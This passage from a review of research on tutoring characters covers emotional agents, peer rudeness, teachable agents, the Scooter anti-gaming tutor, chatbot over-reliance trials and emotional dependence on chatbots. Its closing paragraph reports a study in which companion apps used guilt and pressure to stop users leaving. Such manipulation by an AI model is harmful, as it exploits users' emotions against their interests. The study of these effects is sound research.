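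Children may benefit more than adults. *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education*, by Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues, cites a then unpublished meta-analysis of school students that found an advantage of 0.42 for learning and 0.48 for motivation. That meta-analysis is apparently an early version of *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025).

The largest figures come from Guo and Goh (2015), in *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents*, who looked specifically at characters that use emotion. They pooled 30 results from 2,150 learners and reported correlations of 0.35 with motivation, 0.29 with retention (remembering the material) and 0.26 with transfer (applying it to new problems). If the groups in each comparison are the same size, a correlation r converts to a standardized difference by the formula

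d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For motivation, this gives

d = (2 × 0.35) / √(1 − 0.35²) = 0.70 / 0.937 ≈ 0.75

The same formula gives 0.61 for retention and 0.54 for transfer. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that giving a character emotions would improve learning more than twice as much as adding a character did in the 2021 analysis.

What these numbers mean depends on the comparison group. If it had the same character with a neutral face and voice, the difference measures the effect of emotion. If it had no character, the difference also includes the effects of the character's voice, gestures and any explanations it gave. An emotional character's smiles and frowns may also serve as feedback on answers, as AutoTutor's did. A single average for "affect" combines all of these effects, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to add sympathy, facial expressions or better feedback. Small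 studies with disappointing results are also less likely to be published, which would inflate these averages.

Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reviewing 44 studies that compared one character with another. School students usually preferred characters close to their own age, and in two studies they preferred characters of their own ethnicity, but matching these preferences did not reliably lead to more learning. The characters' behavior mattered more than their age or ethnicity. Characters that gave hints, or asked questions and followed them with full explanations, tended to produce better results, as human teachers do with the same techniques.

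In one experiment in that review, children under a light mental load did better with an enthusiastic character, while those under a heavy load did better with a neutral one. If that result holds up, a tutor should become less enthusiastic as the exercise gets harder, which is when many designers would add encouragement.

*A Systematic Review of Pedagogical Agents' Persona, Motivation, and Cognitive Load Implications* (2014) examined 99 outcome measures and concluded that learners may prefer having a character, but motivation improves only for some groups and under some conditions.

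### Insults between friends

Polite tutors and cheerful characters imitate a considerate stranger. Friends often treat each other differently, as Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's account of rapport predicts. They argued that friendliness matters less as two people get to know each other. In *Rudeness and Rapport*, Ogan, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) studied how friends behave when one teaches the other. They analysed online chats between pairs of high-school students who spent an hour on algebra, with one student in each pair randomly chosen as the tutor. Fifty-four pairs were friends and six were strangers.

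The students being taught were often rude. They told their tutors "your horrible at this", boasted, complained and challenged what the tutor had written. Among friends, tutors whose partners did more of this tended to learn more. Among strangers, this behavior was strongly associated with the tutor learning less. Ogan and colleagues concluded that a learning companion should start out polite and gradually introduce playful insults as it gets to know the student.

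The evidence for this is weak. Nobody assigned students to be rude, so pairs who traded insults may have been closer friends or more absorbed in the work. The statistical model for friends explained only 7 percent of the differences in learning and was not significant as a whole (p = 0.1). A program also chose the model's predictors from several candidates, which tends to make the chosen ones look stronger than they are. The result for strangers comes from only twelve people.

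The average student also learned almost nothing in these sessions. Friends' scores rose by 0.02 on the researchers' measure, while strangers' scores fell by 0.17. The correlation with rudeness therefore comes from comparing students who improved with students who got worse during a fairly ineffective lesson.

Ogan and colleagues also suggest that friendliness makes insults more beneficial, but their results, if anything, suggest the opposite. The combination of insults and positive talk had a negative coefficient (p = 0.06), which ordinarily means that the link between insults and learning weakens as positive talk increases.

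The insults may have helped tutors learn because some also asked for a better explanation. One student, for example, rudely demanded that the tutor say something understandable, and tutors learn by working out better explanations. Tutors replied with a plain message about the algebra 57 percent of the time after an insult, compared with 46 percent after a friendly remark. A designer who copied the insults but left out the demands might get none of the benefit.

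Politeness may suit pairs who are not close. Later research on students tutoring one another found that tutors with a weaker relationship to their partner could help the partner learn by hedging instructions with phrases such as "maybe" or "I think". A new user and a tutoring program are also strangers, so this finding fits the results for beginners with polite tutors better than it fits the idea of a sarcastic companion.

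Justine Cassell, one of the researchers on the insult study, and her laboratory then followed 12 pairs of teenagers, half of them friends, who taught each other algebra face to face once a week for five weeks. The students rated their rapport after each session, and the researchers coded smiles, nods, insults, shared memories and more than 20 other behaviours. According to *Peer Tutoring Studies (2012-2015)*, a summary of the project, the results led Cassell's group to replace positivity in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's definition with the management of face, because teenagers could strengthen a friendship with either praise or an insult. The group kept the definition's other two parts, mutual attention and coordination.

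This revision makes rapport harder to program. A tutor can add friendliness to every message, but to manage face it has to judge how a particular student will take a remark at that moment. Cassell's group proposed software that keeps a running estimate of the relationship and waits for the student's reaction before deciding whether a remark has worked. This brings back the problem of detection, which politeness and friendly characters had seemed to avoid.

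### Matching a student's speech

Coordination may be easier for software to imitate than friendship. One form of coordination is talking the way the student does. Samantha Finkelstein, Cassell and others built a virtual classmate for third graders who spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect that schools often treat as incorrect. The classmate spoke the standard English that teachers expect, the children's own dialect, or a mixture of the two. The children did best at science when it used their dialect throughout.

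The children may have felt closer to a classmate who sounded like them, or they may have found the speech easier to follow. A child who does not have to translate between dialects has more attention left for the science. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure both the rapport the children felt and how well they understood the speech.

People in conversation tend to drift towards each other's pitch and rhythm, and Nichola Lubold and colleagues made a robot that did the same. In an early experiment, adults felt more strongly that they were with a social partner when a robot combined small talk with an adapted voice than when it only made small talk, but this result doesn't show whether they learned more.

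The group then had middle-school students teach a robot how to solve ratio problems. One version of the robot talked only about the mathematics, a second also made small talk, and a third made small talk and matched the student's pitch. Students learned most from teaching the third. No version matched pitch without small talk, so it is unclear whether matching pitch helps on its own. The result is consistent with the idea that coordination contributes more to learning than friendliness alone, and unlike the evidence on insults, it comes from a randomized comparison. The experiment needs repeating with larger groups.

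### Working harder for a software pupil

Lubold's robot was a teachable agent, a character that the student teaches. The best-known example is Betty's Brain, from Vanderbilt University. Students teach Betty by drawing a map of causes and effects, in which an arrow might show that algae produce oxygen. Betty answers questions by following the arrows, so a wrong arrow leads to a wrong answer. Students can then have Betty take a quiz, and if she scores poorly, they go back to the reading to find out what they got wrong.

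In a study published in 2009, Catherine Chase, Doris Chin, Marily Oppezzo and Daniel Schwartz tested whether having a pupil to teach affects learning. All the eighth-graders in the experiment used the same software to study biology, but some believed they were teaching a character and the others believed they were learning for themselves. Those who believed they were teaching spent more time on activities such as reading and learned more, especially if they had been doing poorly at school. Chase and colleagues called this the protégé effect.

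The design is unusually clean because only the students' idea of whom they were working for differed, while the lesson, feedback and quizzes were the same for everyone. It also separates the effect of a relationship from that of warmth, since the extra effort did not depend on the character comforting or praising anyone. The extra reading may fully explain the extra learning, in which case other ways of getting students to read for longer could work just as well.

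Chase and colleagues then asked fifth-graders to think aloud while they worked. Children with a software pupil again spent longer on learning activities, and they talked about the character as if it had thoughts and responsibilities. They were also more willing to acknowledge mistakes and look for the causes. A wrong answer may be easier to examine when it is partly Betty's, because the student can correct her and save face without a tutor having to word the criticism carefully.

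Students don't have to be nice to a character to learn from teaching it. In *"Oh, dear Stacy!" Social Interaction, Elaboration, and Learning with Teachable Agents* (Ogan, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012), children thought aloud as they taught a character called Stacy. According to the summary of Cassell's project, children who insulted the character learned more than those who were polite to it, and those who addressed it as "you" learned more than those who called it "she" or "it".

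Addressing Stacy directly is probably a sign of involvement. A child who mutters "you forgot the minus sign" is following each step, while one who tells the researcher "it got that wrong" is only observing. The insults may also be a sign of involvement, because a student has to notice a mistake and care about it before getting annoyed. Neither habit necessarily causes learning. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning children to a pupil that invites teasing or one that does not, and then testing both groups on the algebra.

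## Gaming the system and the tutor that showed disapproval

Some students game a tutoring system by guessing until it accepts an answer or clicking through its hints to the last one. In the mid-2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to stop this with a cartoon dog that looked angry when students did it. Fewer students gamed the system when the dog was on the screen. If the dog helped them learn, it was probably because of the extra exercises it assigned rather than its disapproval.

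### How students game a tutor

Cognitive tutors mark each step immediately, so that students can correct a mistake before it spoils the rest of the problem. This also lets students guess by typing 1, 2, 3 and so on until the tutor accepts an answer. Some students also click through the hints without reading them, which researchers call help abuse.

*Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* (Baker, Corbett and Koedinger) reports that very few students spend more than a quarter of their time gaming the system. Those who do it tend to know less than their classmates at the start. Many other students who start behind catch up during the lesson, but those who game fall further behind. *Gaming and confrustion explain learning advantages for a math digital learning game* (Richey, Zhang and colleagues) cites research linking gaming the system in middle-school mathematics to a lower chance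 of going to college. Gaming may not be the cause, because a student who dislikes school is likely both to game the system and to skip college.

*Gaming in Middle Schools* (Belmontes, Fontaine and Genato, 2011) explains that some students game on steps they already know how to do, and that this is not associated with worse results. Harmful gaming occurs on steps the student has not learned. The clicks may look the same in both cases, so a detector also needs the tutor's estimate of what the student knows. Ten quick guesses at the scale of a graph matter little if the student drew the last five graphs correctly, but they are a bad sign if the student has never got one right.

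Some developers tried to make gaming harder by forcing students to wait before each further hint. Students found new ways to game, since a delay does nothing about the wish to avoid the work. They can go back to guessing or, if the tutor volunteers help after several mistakes, make mistakes on purpose. The delay also holds up students who have read the first hint carefully and need the second.

### What Scooter did

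Scooter the Tutor was a puppy that Baker and his colleagues adapted from Microsoft's Office Assistant. They added it to a tutor that teaches middle-school students to draw scatterplots. In one problem, Samantha wants to know whether her dog eats more on days when he exercises more. The student has to decide which variables suit a scatterplot, choose a scale for each axis and plot the points. A common mistake is to pick a categorical variable, such as the brand of dog food, which belongs on a bar graph.

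While a student worked normally, Scooter looked happy and occasionally displayed a positive message. When a student started gaming, Scooter looked sad and then increasingly angry, and told the student to work carefully. If the student reached the right answer by gaming, Scooter assigned a few exercises on the skipped material. These tested either a concept behind the skipped step or the step's role in the whole solution.

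Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues explain in *The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* why Scooter was designed to look angry. A human tutor would lose patience with a student who guessed every number from 1 to 38, so the designers hoped that an angry face would remind students of ordinary social rules. Earlier research suggested that people react less strongly to assertive behaviour from a computer than from a person, so an angry cartoon dog should upset students less than an angry teacher. Unlike the Shakeup version of AutoTutor, which blamed students for being frustrated, Scooter reacted only to something they had chosen to do.

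The exercises instead gave students a second chance to learn what they had skipped and made gaming a poor way to save time.

Scooter's detector was more than 80 percent accurate at telling students who gamed from those who did not, even with new students and new lessons. About half of its mistakes were false alarms and half were missed cases. A false alarm did little harm, because a student who knew the material could answer the exercises quickly and move on. Rodrigo and colleagues call this design "fail-soft". The term fits the exercises better than Scooter's anger, since a student who has done nothing wrong may resent an accusing look.

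Software generally detects gaming more reliably than feelings. Richey and colleagues built gaming detectors for a decimals lesson that agreed with human coders at a kappa of 0.50 while students solved problems and 0.95 while they answered multiple-choice questions about their reasoning. *Exploring the relationships between design, students' affective states, and disengaged behaviors* (Doddannara, Gowda and colleagues, 2011) reports kappas of only 0.23 to 0.40 for detectors of boredom, confusion, frustration and concentration in an algebra tutor. The log records the actions that make up gaming but only indirect traces of boredom. But Richey's coders also worked from the logs, so their agreement with the software cannot prove what a student intended.

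### The 46-point gain

Baker and others first tested Scooter in schools in the Pittsburgh suburbs, where students had already used similar software for months (*Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2006). Observers saw 33 percent of students gaming without Scooter and 18 percent with it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The control lesson came first, so the order may explain part of the difference.

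Test scores rose by 22 percentage points without Scooter and by 25 with it, but the difference was not reliable. If both groups had started at 40 percent, for example, their normalized gains would have been 22/60 and 25/60, or 0.37 and 0.42.

Scooter became known because scores rose by 46 points among the third of its users who received the most exercises. In earlier studies, and in this study's control condition, students who gamed the system a lot had learned less than others. If the thirds were equal in size, the remaining users must have gained about 14.5 points on average, given the overall average gain of 25.

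Some of that gap would have appeared even if the exercises had taught nothing. A group can gain 46 points on average only if it starts at 54 percent or lower, so these students had a lot of room to improve. Some students who score low on a first test also just had a bad day, and their scores tend to rise the next time, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences in knowledge, the rest is luck, and these students started 20 points below the class average. We would then expect them to gain back 30 percent of those 20 points, or 6 points, through regression to the mean alone.

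Regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have lifted the students who gamed in the control condition. Selection is harder to rule out. Scooter assigned exercises only after a student had reached an answer, so students who got through more problems had more chances to receive them. The students with the most exercises may therefore have been those who gamed but also got through many problems.

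Comparing all students who had Scooter with all who didn't avoids this problem and suggests a much smaller benefit. If Scooter made no difference to the other two-thirds, an overall advantage of 3 points would mean it added about 9 points for the third who received the most exercises. Even that gain could be due to chance.

Scooter's displays of anger were not associated with better learning or less gaming. But students who gamed more also saw more of the anger, which could hide a deterrent effect. The trial also did not test the exercises and the anger separately. The dog's face, the warnings or the prospect of extra work may have kept some students from gaming at all. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a school would lose much by leaving the anger out, and England's standards for AI products in schools already rule out guilt and fear as motivators.

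Baker and colleagues illustrate the role of the exercises with two students who began with the same misconception about which variables belong on a scatterplot. Pat, whose tutor did not include Scooter the dog, gamed 19 times on the relevant steps and still had the misconception on the final test. Chris gamed 32 times, received six sets of exercises from Scooter and answered correctly on the test. Because Chris never stopped gaming, the researchers attribute the improvement to the extra practice. They conclude that a tutor may not need to eliminate gaming if it can make up for the lost learning.

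Their figures also suggest that Chris had about 50% more practice than Pat, even without counting the exercises. Pat gamed 4.75 times per completed problem and Chris 5.4 times, which means Pat finished four problems and Chris about six.

### Scooter in the Philippines and Massachusetts

Researchers later tested Scooter in the Philippines, Mexico and Costa Rica, where students had never used this kind of software. Any differences from the Pittsburgh results could therefore reflect either culture or inexperience. To separate the two, Belmontes and colleagues repeated the study in Southbridge, Massachusetts, with American students who were also new to such software.

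| Trial | Gain without Scooter | Gain with Scooter | Which third of Scooter's users gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh suburbs | 22 points | 25 points | Those with the most exercises (46 points) |
| Quezon City, Philippines | Slightly higher, not significant | Slightly lower, not significant | Those with a moderate number (52 points) |
| Southbridge, Massachusetts | 8 points | 17 points | Those with the fewest |

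The Philippine trial had 126 students aged about 12 to 14, who used the tutor for 80 minutes. Their average score rose from 17 to 61 percent, a normalized gain of 0.53, but those with Scooter learned no more than those without it. The third of students who received the most exercises gained 36 points and the third who received the fewest gained 31, but the differences among the thirds could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

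In Massachusetts, students who used Scooter gained more than those who didn't, but with 139 students the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). Scores rose from 60 to 77 percent with Scooter and from 68 to 76 percent without it, so the normalized gains were 17/40 = 0.43 and 8/32 = 0.25. The two groups finished only one point apart, so most of Scooter's advantage comes from the lower starting score of the students who used it. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern if those students had been unlucky on the first test.

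A different third of the students gained most in each of the three trials, so the 46-point figure is a poor guide to what the exercises usually achieve. Belmontes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their findings match the earlier American ones and describe Scooter as highly successful in the Philippines, but neither claim fits the results.

In the Philippines, Scooter also failed to reduce gaming. Students with the dog gamed 18.8 percent of the time and students without it 12.0 percent, a difference at the edge of significance (p = 0.05). The paper gives an effect size of 1.86, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.36. Many students told the researchers that they had gamed on purpose to get more of the exercises, which they found helpful. The exercises therefore rewarded gaming in Quezon City, although they had been extra work for students in Pittsburgh.

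### What students felt about the dog

Rodrigo and colleagues found no significant difference in boredom, confusion or engagement between Filipino students who had Scooter and those who did not. Boredom often precedes gaming, so a character that reduced one might be expected to reduce the other. Observers labeled each student's feelings 48 times during the lesson. Students with Scooter were bored in 6.6 percent of observations, compared with 6.0 percent for those without it, confused in 52 percent, compared with 47 percent, and engaged in 37 percent, compared with 43 percent. Boredom was equally likely to persist from one observation to the next in both groups. The angry faces did not seem to upset students much, since frustration was below half a percent in both groups.

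An earlier study of an ecology tutor had a similar outcome. A companion called Paul looked worried when students seemed unmotivated and urged them to try harder. Students learned more from the version with Paul, but their feelings during the lesson hardly changed, except that periods of delight lasted longer.

Reports differ on whether students liked Scooter because they describe different students. In the United States, students generally disliked the dog, and those who received many exercises, the students Scooter was designed to help, liked it less than those who received few. Filipino students rated Scooter positively on all seven survey questions, regardless of how many exercises they had received. Their average rating for the statement that the dog genuinely cared about their learning was 5.55 on a six-point scale.

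We should not read much into that number. Students in Metro Manila gave Grimace, the character that had not improved their algebra, nearly the same ratings for caring. Rodrigo and colleagues suggest that Scooter may have been popular because it was new, or because students treated its exercises as help. The Filipino students also disagreed, on average, that Scooter was irritable, so many of them may not have noticed that the dog looked annoyed with them.

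The Massachusetts trial could have shown whether first-time users in America liked Scooter too. Belmontes and colleagues gave students a questionnaire about the dog but published only the test results.

### Friendly characters and badly designed help

Of these trials, the Philippine one comes closest to showing that a character encouraged gaming. Even there, students said they wanted the exercises, which they might have wanted just as much from a tutor with no dog. No experiment has shown that praise, sympathy, politeness or small talk makes students game more, but few researchers have looked for such an effect, so the lack of evidence is not strong reassurance.

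There is more evidence about lesson design. Doddannara and colleagues drew on a project that had compared dozens of features of algebra lessons with how much students gamed the system or drifted off task. The features that predicted these behaviours included how often the last hint gave the exact answer, how many hints referred to abstract principles, and whether students could tell what the toolbar icons meant. Students gamed less in lessons where they simply solved equations.

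Doddannara's group then used a year of records from 58 students to test whether feelings explained the connection. None of the 84 features had a significant link with boredom, which counts against the theory that certain designs bore students, who then game the system. One of these features, how many hints used polite wording, also had no significant link with confusion, frustration or concentration. The analysis compared only 21 lessons, so it could have missed weak or moderate relationships. It was also observational, so a confusing topic might lead designers to write longer explanations and students to game, without the explanations causing the gaming.

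Students may even game the system less when the presentation is friendly. Richey and colleagues analysed 174 students who learned about decimals from either a plain tutor or Decimal Point, a game set in an amusement park with six characters who guide players and cheer them on. Both versions had the same problems and feedback on answers. The average probability of gaming the system during problem solving was 0.14 with Decimal Point and 0.27 with the plain tutor. Students who used Decimal Point also scored higher on tests straight afterwards and a week later.

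Once the researchers accounted for gaming the system, the game no longer had a significant advantage on either test. This fits the theory that the game helped because students stopped guessing and did the mathematics. But the researchers didn't assign students to guess, and those who found decimals hardest may have guessed most. The trial also can't separate the effect of the cheerful characters from the effects of the fun of hitting gophers, the story or the park setting.

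### Asking a chatbot for the answer

A student can get an answer from an ordinary chatbot without exploiting anything, because typing "solve this" is a normal use of the product. This may still be over-reliance, where the tutor does thinking the student needs to do to learn. The distinction between harmful and harmless gaming also applies to chatbots. A student who asks for a solution after finishing the problem is checking their work, while one who asks first may learn nothing. A chatbot without a student model can't easily distinguish the two.

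*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this, a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school. It was first released as a working paper and then published in PNAS in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

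In each session, students practised problems on material they had already covered in class. One group used only notes and the textbook. A second also had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints and withheld full solutions. All three groups then took an exam without any help.

| | Practice, compared with no AI | Unaided exam, compared with no AI |
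|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127 percent higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If students without AI had averaged 40 points out of 100 on both parts, those with GPT Base would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor would have scored about 91 in practice and 40 on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

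An early draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students using GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them, but did not notice that they were learning less. Students using GPT Tutor more often asked for help or attempted an answer themselves. Students' judgement of their own learning was as unreliable as it had been with the older tutors.

The chatbots differed in accuracy as well as safeguards. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT Base solved the problems correctly only half the time and used a wrong method in 42 percent of cases. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions. Some students with GPT Base may have done badly on the exam because they had studied wrong methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which largely removes that problem but makes copying more tempting.

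GPT Tutor was also instructed to be encouraging and to tell students they could work out the problem. This encouragement evidently did not prevent the program from limiting over-reliance, but the trial cannot show whether it helped. GPT Tutor removed the harm, but its students did no better on the exam than those with a textbook, even though they scored more than twice as high in practice.

### What other trials of chatbots found

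In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, their review of generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they had collected, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, and 42 of those were about tools for students. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use consistently improved learning. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*

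One study in the review shows how students can use a different program to get around a well-designed tutor. Hint delays had failed for much the same reason, since students found another way to get the answer. Rismanchian and colleagues compared text problems on an American mathematics platform, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they could not. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems relative to the graph problems and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. The comparison was not a randomized trial, but a general decline in effort would not explain the difference between the two kinds of problem.

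Restricting access does not always help either. In a Spanish university trial by Rotter and colleagues, a program decided whether and when students could use AI for a reading task. These students scored higher than those with unlimited access but no better than those with no AI at all, which resembles the result for GPT Tutor. Two American trials found no significant benefit from making students try first or from offering help when they seemed to be struggling.

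Cao and colleagues had 199 American college students practise a topic with feedback from a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5. One group got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while the other got encouragement, prompts and hints first. The group given immediate answers scored higher on the final test, but the other group felt more encouraged and independent and reported more mental effort.

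The students in this study and in Bastani and colleagues' were in different situations, so the findings may not contradict each other as they seem to. Cao's students received feedback on tasks they were working through, so an answer came with an explanation and they could compare it with their own work. In the Turkish classrooms, students could ask for a complete solution before writing anything, and it was often wrong. Cao's participants were also adults recruited online, who may have had less reason to avoid the work than teenagers in a school lesson. The second group received encouragement together with delayed answers, so the trial does not show that encouragement itself lowered scores.

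Requiring students to demonstrate the skill may matter more than the rules about hints. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for American middle schools. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only where students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and it produced no significant overall improvement on a later test. Corbett's programming tutor had used a similar mastery rule decades earlier.

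## Emotional dependence on a tutor or chatbot

A student can come to need a chatbot for comfort or company, as well as for answers. This is emotional dependence if it harms the student or takes the place of other people. Researchers have rarely looked for it among users of tutoring software, so most of the evidence comes from adults who talk to chatbots.

### What the tutoring studies left out

Most experiments with older tutors were too short to reveal dependence. Students used AutoTutor for an hour, and sessions with Casey lasted a few minutes. None of the trials described so far reports whether students missed the tutor afterwards or spent less time with other people.

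Robots have sometimes been used in classrooms for longer periods, but Smakman, Konijn and Vogt (2022), in *Do Robotic Tutors Compromise the Social-Emotional Development of Children?*, found no systematic long-term evaluation of possible harm. They interviewed nine Dutch primary-school teachers who had used robots with 2,660 children in total. The teachers saw little threat to children's social development, though none had measured it. Each child had worked with a robot between one and sixteen times in ten weeks, for up to an hour at a time. The researchers recruited partly through robot companies' newsletters, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Many students use chatbots at home every day without a teacher, and the researchers warned that using robots this way could raise new problems.

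In some long trials, children lost interest. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes one in which toddlers had a robot in their playroom for several hours a day, and some ignored it after about two months. But that robot had a limited repertoire, whereas a language model can keep producing new responses.

Other long-term studies treated a lasting bond as a goal. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, followed 17 preschoolers through eight storytelling sessions with a robot over two months. Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues (2024), in *Back to School*, had 113 children practise mathematics with a robot, with a nine-month break before the last session. They found that personalizing the conversation helped sustain the relationship. Researchers could also use such a break to ask whether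 children missed the robot, which is more relevant to dependence than whether they were pleased to see it again.

A few reports do mention distress. In *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use* (2020), two autistic children worried about their robot, Kiwi, leaving, and one said he would miss it. Another child spoke more with her classmates because she talked about Kiwi at school, so the robot added to her human contact rather than displacing it. *UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* (2021) describes a pupil who told her father she was sad after researchers removed a robot called Pepper from her school. When Zhao and McEwen revisited 19 families four years after lending them a reading robot, 18 still had it, often as a keepsake. Keeping a childhood toy is not dependence, and the study could not test how the children would have reacted to losing the robot because nobody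 took it away.

Short, supervised sessions leave the question unanswered. They are no evidence that a tutor available all evening is safe.

### What counts as dependence

Attachment theory defines attachment more narrowly than fondness. An attached person stays close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore and is upset by separation. Onour Impram and Attila Szabo checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against definitions of this kind. They found that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. Seeking reassurance from a chatbot is not in itself a disorder, but it becomes problematic use when people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life or continue despite harm.

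The reviewers mainly conclude that researchers have measured such attachment poorly. Their review does not show that it never happens. Two of the 12 studies were preprints, and the set was not exhaustive. The records of the original search had not survived, so the reviewers had to recheck the sources and reconstruct the selection.

One questionnaire item in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reads, "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI." Someone can agree with that and still have plenty of friends. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that other scales, which ask about craving and withdrawal, may not separate emotional dependence from practical dependence. For example, a student who panics when a chatbot fails the night before an exam may miss its explanations rather than its company.

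According to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), a better study would need months of use, a record of contact, an interruption, and a question about whether the relationship matters to the person. Schools could meet these conditions fairly easily, since tutoring software already logs its use and summer holidays interrupt it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

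In the best-known trial, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal topics (such as the history of technology) or anything they liked.

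The researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about distress at separation from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. The average was only 1.45 after the first week. At the end of the study, people who had used either voice were slightly less dependent than those who had used text, after adjustment for time spent with the chatbot (coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one). These advantages faded among people who talked for longer, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

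Adjusting for time spent may overstate the voices' advantage. People used the expressive voice for 6.16 minutes a day and text for 4.35, so the voice itself seems to have increased use. Longer use was associated with more dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10. If that means 0.10 points for each daily minute, the extra 1.8 minutes would be associated with about 0.18 points more dependence, more than the 0.11-point advantage.

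Unexpectedly, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own (−0.06), though also slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, the link between time spent and dependence was strongest for non-personal topics, which most resemble tutoring. Fang and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving. If so, the scale may have measured some over-reliance as well as a need for comfort.

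Time spent with ChatGPT had the clearest association with the outcomes. People who talked to it for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. A year-long study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, suggests that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, though it was also observational. Fang's trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

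### Making a chatbot warmer

Another month-long trial varied the chatbot's warmth directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold to warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

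People liked the warm versions more at first, but their lead in ratings of engagement shrank from 11 points out of 100 to 4 over the month. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It grew over time, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Warmth did not make the chatbot seem more helpful, and it had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional health.

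Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder at parting, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. They found it in 23 percent of participants. But the researchers sorted people by whether each of these two measures rose or fell, so about a quarter would have landed in this group if both had moved at random.

For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, one more person in every 11 showed it than with neither, an increase of about 9 points. Warmth therefore seems to move a small share of ordinary adults toward this pattern within a month, though nobody has shown that they are later harmed.

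Discussing emotional topics increased people's reliance on the chatbot in Kirk's trial, whereas discussing personal topics was associated with less dependence in Fang's. The two trials made different comparisons. Kirk measured reliance by asking whether people would act on the chatbot's advice and wanted to discuss problems with it, and the other group in that trial debated government policy, which gives people little reason to do either.

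### How dependence could develop

**Availability** is the most obvious possible cause of dependence. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that seemed to come from teenagers. Many users valued getting support at once, without an appointment or a parent's permission. One described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack when the site was down.

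These accounts show what can happen but not how often it happens, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse. The writers' ages are a language model's guesses, based on clues such as mentions of school. No trial discussed here randomly varied how many hours a day people had access to a chatbot.

**Memory** seems to have less effect than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. These participants noticed the memory and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but it had little effect on most other outcomes. A month of short chats may be too little history for memory to matter. Ligthart's result with children suggests that personal details can help sustain a bond over a longer period. Some of the Reddit users also described the disappearance of a familiar character's wording and emojis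 as a real loss.

Flattery could make a chatbot more comfortable company than people who disagree with the user. One Reddit user wrote of having expectations that real people now found harder to meet. But neither month-long trial varied flattery separately, so the results cannot show the effect of praise or agreement alone.

The most direct tests concern chatbots that discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with six popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so such replies are a design choice.

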